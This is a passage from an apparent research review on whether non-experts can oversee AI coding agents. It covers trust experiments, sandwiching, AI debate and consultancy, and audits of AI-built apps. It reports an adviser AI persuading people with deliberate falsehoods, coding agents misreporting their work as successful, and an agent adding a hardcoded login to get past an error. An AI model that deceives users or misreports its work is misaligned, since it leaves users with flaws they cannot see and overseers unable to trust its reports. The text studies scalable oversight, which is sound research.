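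Speed and confidence changed more. When people caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

The display's design may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared its checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting got a green tick. Participants could also open the website and do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. The shop owner can't do the work herself, so she would depend more on the ticks.

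### Learning from an agent's failures

People who miss errors at first might still learn which agents to distrust, and they do seem to learn from errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI that drew diagrams, with its error rate set to 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the AI less when they saw more errors. Mistakes on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than mistakes on hard ones.

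A visible failure might also make people briefly more alert to silent defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure. If one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so this is at most a hint that alertness fades quickly. Over the whole experiment, participants were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

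Learning their own results may have helped participants more. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this and 18 of 35 afterwards. They checked about as often as before, but recognised the defect more often when they did. Practice with the tasks could account for some of the improvement.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why knowing the results matters. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an AI adviser, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against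 the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. They learned something from this feedback, but on the fifth question the adviser still persuaded 61% of those for whom it had been wrong all four times, compared with 95% of those for whom it had been right all four times.

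In the second experiment, another 128 students did the same without seeing the correct answers. This time, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 90%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%.

In both experiments, students had felt unsure about the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. So a third experiment, with 420 students, used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. When students saw the answers, the adviser talked 67% of them out of a correct belief if it had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. When they did not see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

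Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. On questions where they felt confident, they resisted false claims more than true ones. In the second experiment, they also rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one. But suspecting an error on one question did not make them more suspicious on the next. Their trust in the adviser started high and fell only when the researchers confirmed its mistakes.

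Students who claimed more knowledge of physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade. Expertise may help most when it lets a person run a test. The skilled programmers, who did better, could run the code and see what happened, whereas the students were not supposed to consult outside sources and had only the adviser's arguments to go on. Few of the students claimed advanced knowledge, which is another difference from the programmers.

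The persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be among most users of agents. Jones and colleagues told the adviser to be as persuasive as possible, even by making false claims, and did not pay students for accuracy. Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. In a fourth experiment, an AI adviser was still more convincing than human advisers, succeeding 83% of the time compared with 65%. The human advisers were ordinary participants arguing for assigned positions, so the result does not show that people prefer an AI's advice to an expert's.

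The effect of feedback matters more for the shop owner, who gets feedback about refunds but not about hidden properties such as security. A run of successful refunds could make her more willing to believe what the agent says about security, although those refunds are hardly evidence that it is right.

### Longer projects and higher stakes

All these experiments were short. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent about six to ten minutes on a typical task, and even Ma and colleagues' sessions lasted only two hours. The refund tool might take days to build and change many files, and some of its faults could arise only when two parts of the shop's software interact. Defects are easier to miss in a long project, and later work may build on them before anyone notices. But the owner also has time to ask someone else, and weeks of ordinary use that will reveal some defects. Participants in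 these experiments didn't have those weeks, so the results cannot show which effect is larger.

Faults were also far more common in these experiments than a user of a good agent would expect. Every analysis in Virk and Liu's survey contained at least one, two-thirds of the programming tasks began with faulty code, and half of the answers in the display experiment were wrong. People who expect faults probably search harder than someone whose agent has succeeded fifty times in a row, so the experiments may overstate how well people check agents' work.

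Low stakes could have the opposite effect. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said he or she would check more in a high-stakes task, but "these tasks felt low stakes". A shop owner who could lose her business over a data leak has a better reason to be careful than a student or a marketer hoping for a $6 bonus. Extra care would probably have helped the expert who ran out of time before reviewing his agents' work. It might have done less for the programmers who reran the same example, since they were already checking and needed a different test.

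## Experiments that give non-experts help in judging

Programmers who keep rerunning the same example need a better test, and an AI model could suggest one because it often has much more knowledge of the work than they do. But the same model may have made the mistake they are looking for, in which case they are asking for help from the system they are supposed to supervise. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do, using methods that keep working as the systems improve.

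### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed practising on existing models. Her example was getting health advice from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about illness, and Cotra thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it tended to imitate a random internet user, so the challenge was to elicit its best advice. In the discussion under her post, Cotra endorsed the condition that experts, and any data from them, be kept out of the training process entirely.

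Researchers call this kind of experiment sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set it out as a procedure:

1. The researchers choose a task that the model can do better than most people but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts use the model to do the task. They may question or train it however they like, but they get no help from experts.
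3. They stop when they are convinced that the results are reliable.
4. Experts examine the results and find out how often the non-experts were wrong.
5. The researchers improve the method and start again.

The aim is a method reliable enough to make step 4 unnecessary. One commenter on Cotra's post doubted that this would be easy, since businesses have had the same problem for centuries. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but the commenter expected that an owner who was also an expert on contracts would get a much better one than the two could produce together.

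Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant built by Anthropic, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so even capable readers were effectively non-experts.

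Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
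| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

On both tasks, people using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. For the stories, participants asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the text for that quotation. The exam questions came with no text to search, so participants asked for definitions first, or asked the model about each option separately and looked for contradictions.

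Some features of the experiment favored the method. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which isn't possible when supervising new work. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best person in each group, who had beaten the model unaided. Participants could also be badly overconfident. On the 84 exam questions where the combined vote indicated near certainty, its answer was right only 81% of the time.

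These experiments are now out of date, because today's models do so well on exam questions like these that they no longer score between non-experts and experts.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

When people and a model together outscore either alone, perhaps the people are simply answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the others, rather than catching its mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, later presented at the AAAI conference) suggested this explanation after a reanalysis of the exam transcripts. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

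An invented example shows how much this strategy can achieve without any checking. Suppose a person takes a test of 100 four-option questions. She knows the material behind 50 of them and gets 95% of those right. She guesses the other 50 and gets a quarter right, so she scores 47.5 + 12.5 = 60%. The model scores 70% on both halves. If she answers the half she knows and copies the model on the rest, she scores 47.5 + 35 = 82.5%.

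That is more than 12 points above the model's score, yet she caught none of its errors on the unfamiliar half, where she copied all 15 of its wrong answers. The shop owner does much the same when she corrects the agent's refund rules but trusts it on login checks.

The advantage also disappears as the model improves. If the model gets 95% right on both halves, she scores 95% too. If it gets 99% right, insisting on her own answers lowers the score to 97%.

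The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever strategy people use. But the story task did not show the pattern. This fits the explanation, since participants who had not read the story had few answers of their own to fall back on. Looking up the model's quotations may have helped more in that task.

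### Trying to beat simple deference

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that most participants knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so participants who always copied its answers would score 75%.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after an open-ended chat with GPT-3.5. They scored 55% beforehand. Those who only chatted scored 69% afterwards, significantly worse than if they had copied the model's answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, about the same as copying.

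Each of the 192 participants got exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants answered 72 of these questions correctly. In 20 of the 72, the model gave the right answer during the chat anyway. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Questioning therefore seems to have exposed about a fifth of the errors, and luck probably helped, since each question had only two options. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

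The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw GPT-4's answer and a warning that it was not always correct. Half also got a list of six things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer. For one translation into Lojban, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the words that differed between the two options.

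The lists did not help. People with them scored 73%, and people without them scored 74%. One reason may be that the lists were poor. Recchia and colleagues showed experts the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and the experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An expert's checklist might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one.

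Researching a question also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Someone with no medical training who reads about surgery for twenty minutes may miss evidence that an answer is wrong.

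Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Most people who saw the answers scored within a few points of GPT-4's own 75%. Seeing the answers may have helped weak researchers and hindered strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

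### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually assign each model an answer. The models then argue over several rounds and can respond to each other's earlier arguments. The judge is in the position of Goldman's novice, who has to choose between two experts. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. If so, the model with the true answer would have an advantage even if the judge knew little about the subject.

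In consultancy, one AI model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and a judge decides whether to accept it. Researchers usually use it as a comparison for debate, and the results depend heavily on how the model's answer is chosen. In the standard version, researchers assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes everything scores 50%. In "open" consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, so the same judge scores whatever the model would score alone.

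If a model is right 75% of the time and judges reach 65% accuracy after a debate, they have done better than a gullible judge would in standard consultancy but worse than one would in open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight procedure had helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a frontier model.

Open consultancy is the better comparison if the agent is honest but makes mistakes, because it is closer to what the judge would otherwise do, which is accept the agent's answer. If the agent might be trying to deceive her, she can't rely much on its past accuracy. Standard consultancy is then the better comparison, because it tests whether she can resist a persuasive argument for a false answer.

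In several earlier experiments, debate worked well when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the text too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her weigh it.

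### Non-programmers judging code

A research group at New York University tested debate with a real gap in expertise by asking people who could not program to judge code. The judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. In some sessions two models debated the question, and in others a single consultant argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The judges also had a search engine but visited less than one website on average.

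The group ran two small pilots with five judges, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then stopped. The models, now more than two years old, were not good enough at arguing for wrong answers. They could not make a competent case for the wrong output on easy functions, and on harder ones they made too many mistakes whichever side they argued. Claude 3 Opus, which the group used in the second pilot, also refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. Even when the group supplied doctored step-by-step records of the program's run to support the wrong answers, the arguments contained obvious mistakes.

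As a result, judges did well even with a lone consultant, so there was no skilled deception for debate to expose. The pilots are therefore not evidence against debate. They are also weak evidence that non-programmers can judge code, because a judge who rejects a clumsy false argument may still accept a skilful one.

### Debate against a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and collected 507 judgments from non-experts across five experiments. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or 3D-printed organs. They then read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant, and in most of the experiments they chose again.

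| Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Weighted vote after a debate | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Going by the percentages, debate led 19 people to switch from a wrong answer to the right one and four to switch the other way. Consultancy corrected 16 people and misled 18, so the group became no more accurate, but its average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

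The starting score for debate is below the 50% that a coin toss would get, largely because of how Carro and colleagues chose their judges and wrote their statements. They first asked each participant about a general belief, such as whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. They kept the numbers of people with true and false beliefs roughly equal, dropping people at random from the larger group if necessary. They also wrote the false statements to fit the false beliefs. Someone who thinks humans never built reliable supersonic aircraft is unlikely to accept that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

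Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44.4% among the 45 people who started with a false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 who started with a true one. The overall gain therefore depends on the mix of the two groups. If four-fifths of the judges had started with a true belief and each group had responded as it did, accuracy would have risen from about 53% to 65%. The gain would have been 12 points instead of 16, but final accuracy would have been higher.

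The debates don't seem to have merely confused people into choosing more or less at random. Confusion would have moved both groups towards 50%, but the people with true beliefs moved further above it. This is modest evidence in debate's favour, since the change within that group was not statistically significant.

The final score is less impressive, at 53 right answers from 92 people. Coin tossing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The score is also only nine points above the final score for consultancy, and chance could easily produce that difference with groups of this size. So there is good evidence that debate improved these judges' answers, but much weaker evidence that it made them better than guessing.

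The weighted vote beat guessing. Carro and colleagues formed the groups after the experiments from people who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to those who were more confident. This works only if confident people are more often right, and here they were. Across the pooled debate judgments, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. This is more encouraging than the result for Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers, who were almost as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed. But even with voting, groups in which most members started with a false belief were right only 44% of the time.

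Discussing a debate in a chat room afterwards did not improve people's accuracy either. It stayed at 62% to 63%, while their confidence rose.

Most of the judges would have been more accurate if they had asked a chatbot, but the rules forbade it. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of the questions correctly before reading any debate. The ban makes sense in an experiment about systems that people cannot trust. But someone whose agent is usually honest might lose accuracy by replacing its direct answer with a debate.

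Debate was also less reliable when AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. People who leave the judging to a reviewing agent therefore can't assume that a debate will help it judge more accurately.

### Written critiques

A written critique is a simpler form of help, in which a model gives the judge a list of possible flaws in a piece of work. Elasky and colleagues tested critiques and debate on programming and logic problems with AI judges. Debate helped with three of five pairs of models, where it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique with no further argument gave most of that benefit.

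In the critic-judge pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of taking its word for them. When a non-expert reads a critique of code, the critic will usually know more than she does, but she may be unable to check its objections. Elasky and colleagues also note that in earlier work, AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented problems. A non-expert may not be able to tell an invented security hole from a real one.

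AI critiques can be very good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 comments on 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and AI reviewers did about as well as the best human ones. But these expert assessments don't show whether reading the critiques would help a non-expert judge the papers.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test of how a critique affects its readers. Four human reviewers read the same AI critique of a conference paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have pulled the scores together, but a test on one paper can't show whether it made them more accurate.

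### How much of the gap remains

Only Bowman and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with experts. Their expert figures are for groups, so the fairest comparison is with the votes of four people. On exam questions, the model's help raised the accuracy of these votes from 66% to 78%, half of the way to the 90% estimated for experts. On the timed stories, it raised accuracy from 50% to 86%, about four-fifths of the way to 94%. But no experts took either test. The first expert figure is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the second comes from readers who had no time limit.

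Recchia and colleagues had experts verify the answers but did not give the test to a separate group of experts. Participants in the second experiment still got about a quarter of the questions wrong after researching each for 20 minutes. Experts would probably have done better, but nobody knows by how much. Carro and colleagues also had no expert group, and no specialist verified the statements in their study, so their results show how much debate changed people's views but not how close those views came to expert judgment.

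Real projects are also harder because they don't come with a clear question. All the participants received one, with the right answer among the options, but the shop owner would have to think of asking whether strangers can open customers' orders. In the experiments on noticing errors, people struggled most with thinking of what might be wrong, and debate or consultancy can begin only after someone has done that.

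A model might still help with that step if it suggested tests instead of offering more arguments. The participants with five minutes to answer questions about a story benefited most from the model, perhaps because they could look up the passages it quoted. The model could give the owner a similar check by suggesting that she log out and try opening a customer's order in her browser.

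## Usage records and surveys of people who build software without programming

Records of people using agents for their own projects look much more encouraging than the experiments. In these records, people who don't work in software do almost as well with a coding agent as software engineers do.

### When describing the task was the obstacle

Non-programmers used to struggle well before they had any work to check. In *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, Feldman and Anderson (2024) asked 67 students with no programming experience to have Codex write short programs. This Codex was an early OpenAI model, not the company's later agent of the same name. Each student saw example inputs with their correct outputs and had to describe the program in words. The model wrote the code, the researchers' website tested it, and the student could reword the description and try again.

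The non-programmers solved an average of 1.4 of their four problems. In an earlier study that used the same problems, students who had taken one programming course solved 2.6 of their first four. One non-programmer submitted 90 descriptions and still solved only two problems. Many blamed the wording of their descriptions. For example, "group" and "set" mean much the same in ordinary speech, but "set" has a technical meaning in programming, and swapping such words could make a description fail. When everyday words were enough, as in a problem that only required counting "&" signs, the non-programmers' descriptions worked more reliably than those of the students who had taken the course.

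Today's agents handle loosely worded requests far better, so these success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The rates also don't measure how well students could check code, because the website told them whether it had passed. Feldman and Anderson designed it this way because students who misjudged the code might otherwise have moved on without finishing the task.

### What Anthropic's records show

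Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the transcripts, and the company's researchers saw only totals for groups of users.

The model inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents like legal filings. Its instructions were not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. It could assign an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

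It also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which commands to run. The shop owner's project would probably look similar, with her setting the refund rules and the agent writing the code. A missing login check might not be on the list of decisions, because nobody may have considered it.

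To compare results, Anthropic used a strict measure, "verified success", which requires some hard evidence in the transcript, and a looser one that includes partial success:

| Sessions | Users | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced code | Software occupations | 34% | 89% |
| Produced code | Other occupations | 29% | 88% |
| All with a clear goal | Rated novice | 15% | 77% |
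| All with a clear goal | Rated intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |
| Ran into trouble | Rated novice | 4% | 60% |
| Ran into trouble | Rated expert | 15% | about 80% |

Many sessions seem to have gone at least partly well without leaving hard evidence, so the low figures for verified success do not mean that most sessions failed.

"Expert" here means someone with a command of the task, whether or not they can program. The model rated users on a five-point scale by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce and spots a case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language rates as a beginner. The scale mixes domain and technical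 expertise, so the shop owner could score well by stating her refund rules exactly and catching a wrong postage charge, even though she would never find the missing login check.

Recorded success differs a lot between people who understand the problem well and those who don't, mostly between novices and intermediates, but only a little between people with software jobs and those in other occupations. But not everyone in "other occupations" is a non-expert, since scientists are among the larger groups and many of them can program. People also choose their own projects, and those outside software may choose easier ones.

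To compare users of different expertise more fairly, Anthropic matched sessions on the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user had a software job. But the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript. Someone who asks for tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. Similarly, Claude has fewer occasions to correct a user whose session goes smoothly, so she may look more expert. Some of the gap between novices and experts may therefore come from how the study measured expertise and success.

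Experts' and novices' troubled sessions are also hard to compare. Experts ran into trouble less often, and when they did, the work had about twice the estimated value of novices' troubled work, so it was probably harder. Matching sessions on estimated value can only partly correct for this. Novices also gave up more often, with 19% of their troubled sessions failing without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

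### What counts as a success

A success was classed as verified only if the model judged that the user had achieved her goal and the transcript contained at least one hard sign of success. Passing tests, the user's explicit approval, and a commit (a saved version of the code in the project's history) all counted as hard signs.

Suppose the shop owner's agent writes the refund page, runs some tests and commits the code. She refunds an order, sees the money arrive and types "perfect, thank you". The session has all three signs and would very likely count as a verified success, even if anyone who edits the web address can read other customers' orders.

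Passing tests show that the code does what the tests cover, her approval shows that the visible outcome suits her, and a commit shows that somebody, possibly the agent, saved the work. These signs are not much evidence about who can access customer records unless someone tested that access. A defect that causes no visible problem also leaves no sign that would count against the session.

The figures for troubled sessions have the same limitation. Anthropic counted a session as troubled if it contained signs such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. The figures therefore measure only how well people recover from failures that show up in the session, and they would not include the owner's session.

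Even a user's recorded approval depends partly on how readily she expresses it. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, but may also be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

An outside comparison is useful because Anthropic sells Claude Code and used one of its own models as the judge. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. A model gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. When people rated 100 of the sessions, 88 got an average score of at least 50. People therefore seem about as generous as the model, so high success rates are less likely to come only from a lenient AI judge. But people who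 read the same transcripts as the model will also miss any defects that the transcripts don't reveal.

Some failures may also be missing from the logs. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 10% of sessions had failed without being recorded, the average score would fall from 73 to 66.

Counting complaints also misses failures that users don't notice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what its user had asked for or meant. In 23% of these, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, for instance by claiming success. But the researchers counted an episode only if the user objected. If an agent wrongly tells the shop owner that access controls work and she believes it, she has no reason to object, so they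 would not count the episode.

### How equal success can hide unequal checking

Usage records and experiments seem to conflict mainly because they measure different things. The records show how often a session appears to reach its goal, while the experiments show how often people find errors that can be present even when a session appears successful.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be right. Suppose skilled programmers and beginners each complete 100 sessions. In each group, 90 sessions produce software that visibly works, but the agent's first version has a silent defect in 20 of those 90. At the rates Dissanayake and colleagues found, 57% for advanced programmers and 17% for beginners, the programmers would fix about 11 of the 20 defects and the beginners about three. The usage records would show 90 successes for each group, but only about 81 of the programmers' results and 73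 of the beginners' would be sound.

Careful users can look worse in the records because they complain more. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, call a failure visible if the user reacts to it and invisible if she does not. A user may even thank the AI after an invisible failure. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the people least fluent in using AI, compared with 22.1% among the highly fluent. The fluent users had more failures overall because they had many more visible ones. They tended to push back and refine the answer, which makes failures visible.

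This effect does not seem to dominate in Anthropic's data, where experts ran into trouble less often than novices. But the two studies rate different things, fluency with AI and knowledge of the task, and someone can have one without the other.

The size of the hidden difference also depends on how common silent defects are. If only two of the 90 working results had silent defects, instead of 20, the programmers would have less than one extra sound result. Experiments can't show which figure is closer to ordinary use. To find out how much worse off non-experts are, we need to know how carefully they check in practice and how often the finished software has silent defects.

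### What people say they check

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) offers some evidence about how people ordinarily check software made with AI. It surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI and judging the result mainly by whether it runs. The survey compared 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers, recruited through an online research platform.

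All three groups tended to agree that the code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and their answers showed no statistically significant difference on any question about quality. But the questions were general, and agreeing that AI code can hide deeper problems takes much less knowledge than recognising that a page should check who is logged in.

The groups differed more in how often they said they checked code before using it. About 45% of professionals answered "always", while the most common answer among novices was "often", also at about 45%. Non-developers were more likely than the other groups to report checking less frequently, and the only respondents who answered "never" were non-developers.

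The groups differed significantly on only two of seven more specific habits, both about what people do after something goes wrong. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging the code themselves, and to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code. The typical non-developer agreed with the statement about giving up, while the typical professional disagreed.

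All three groups tended to agree that they tested or reviewed code carefully, and that they usually ran it once to see if it worked. For a non-developer, careful testing might mean clicking through a page, while for a professional it might mean trying to break into it. The survey relies on self-reports, so it cannot tell these apart. With 54 people in each group, it could also have missed modest differences.

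Fawzy and colleagues used other survey answers to test whether experience explained the differences between groups. Once they accounted for how long and how intensively people had vibe coded, and how many hours a week they coded in other ways, a person's group no longer predicted the answers about checking or debugging. People who did more of this other coding checked more often, which suggests that practice is associated with checking whichever group people put themselves in. This doesn't make skill irrelevant, because regular coding is much of what separates a professional from a non-developer.

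Less checking can also be sensible. Someone who makes a quiz for a birthday party, for example, has little reason to inspect the code. Among the non-developers, 65% used vibe coding for hobbies or creative projects and only 28% used it for work, compared with 69% of the professionals.

In an earlier review, *Vibe Coding in Practice*, the same team (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) gathered 518 accounts from 101 blogs, articles and other practitioner sources. Many people in these accounts skipped testing or asked the AI to check its own work. The review cannot show how common such weak checking is, because the researchers looked for accounts of people who accepted code with little review and left out experienced developers who had examined it critically.

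### What auditors find in the finished software

An audit can find defects that never appear in a transcript. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications made with Claude Code or with Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept those in which AI had made the first commit and accounted for at least 90% of both commits and lines of code. Of the resulting 9,041 applications, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and the researchers audited a random 200 of these.

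Two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, produced four reports on every application. The researchers removed duplicates and flaws that AI had not introduced, leaving 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent tested whether an attacker could exploit each one, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers independently examined those and confirmed 1,186.

The study found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91%), and the typical flawed application had six. About two-thirds of the flaws were rated high or critical. The method probably missed few flaws, since two outside researchers who audited 20 of the applications without seeing the reports found nothing new.

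The most common kind of flaw was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not. It affected 64% of the applications, including a healthcare platform that exposed customer information. The shop owner's exposed orders would be another example. Injection flaws, which let an attacker enter commands or harmful code in places meant for ordinary input, affected 54%. Faulty login and identity checks affected just over half.

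In more than half of the 1,186 cases, the code broke a security rule that the user's request had not mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. As with the missing holidays in Virk and Liu's experiment, nothing the user saw would have prompted her to think of the rule.

Another 100 flaws came from fixes to other problems. In one application, an agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with the username and password written into the code. The user would have seen only that the error was gone. A further 50 came from unfinished work, including a login page that never checked passwords because the agent had left that step for later. A site owner who tested the page by signing in would have seen it work normally.

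The 91% figure shows that hidden flaws are common in this kind of software, but not that professionals would have done better, because Deng and colleagues did not audit professionally built applications for comparison. They list incidence rates from OWASP, an organisation that tracks security flaws in web applications, including a rate of 3.74% of applications for broken access control. But they warn against comparing the figures directly, because the two datasets cover different software and used different methods. Four AI audits followed by human review might find flaws in most small professional websites too.

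The study also does not show what non-programmers in particular produce, because it selected applications by how much of the code AI had written, and experienced developers also let agents write nearly all of their code. In SWE-chat, the most common type of user kept a steady goal and corrected the agent meticulously, even in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code.

Baumann and colleagues compared AI-written code with human code by running an automatic security scanner on the software before and after each commit and counting the new warnings. Commits written almost entirely by the agent added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 for those that people wrote alone. The same collection of sessions had high success ratings, even though agent-written code added about four times as many new security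 warnings per line as human code.

The scanner's warnings are less certain than flaws a person has confirmed, and people may use agents for different kinds of projects than the ones they code themselves. Even so, the scanner's results support the claim that letting an agent write the code adds risk better than the 91% figure does. Neither study isolates the effect of the user's skill, which would take an audit of similar projects built with the same agent by programmers and non-programmers.

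Deng and colleagues also tested what users could do about the flaws. They chose 70 flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and gave an agent the same task again, three times under each of eight conditions. Because these tasks had all gone wrong once already, the results are more useful for comparing the conditions than for estimating how often agents make such errors.

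| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| The same, asking for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| The same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| The same, asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Short request, with security guidance added to the agent | 11.9% |
| Short request, weaker model | 39.5% |
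| Short request, stronger model | 26.2% |

The shop owner could use the most helpful phrase without understanding any code. Asking for a general review helped little, much like the generic checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The detailed technical request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgement about security. A non-expert who copies technical instructions from the internet to make her request sound professional could get the same result.

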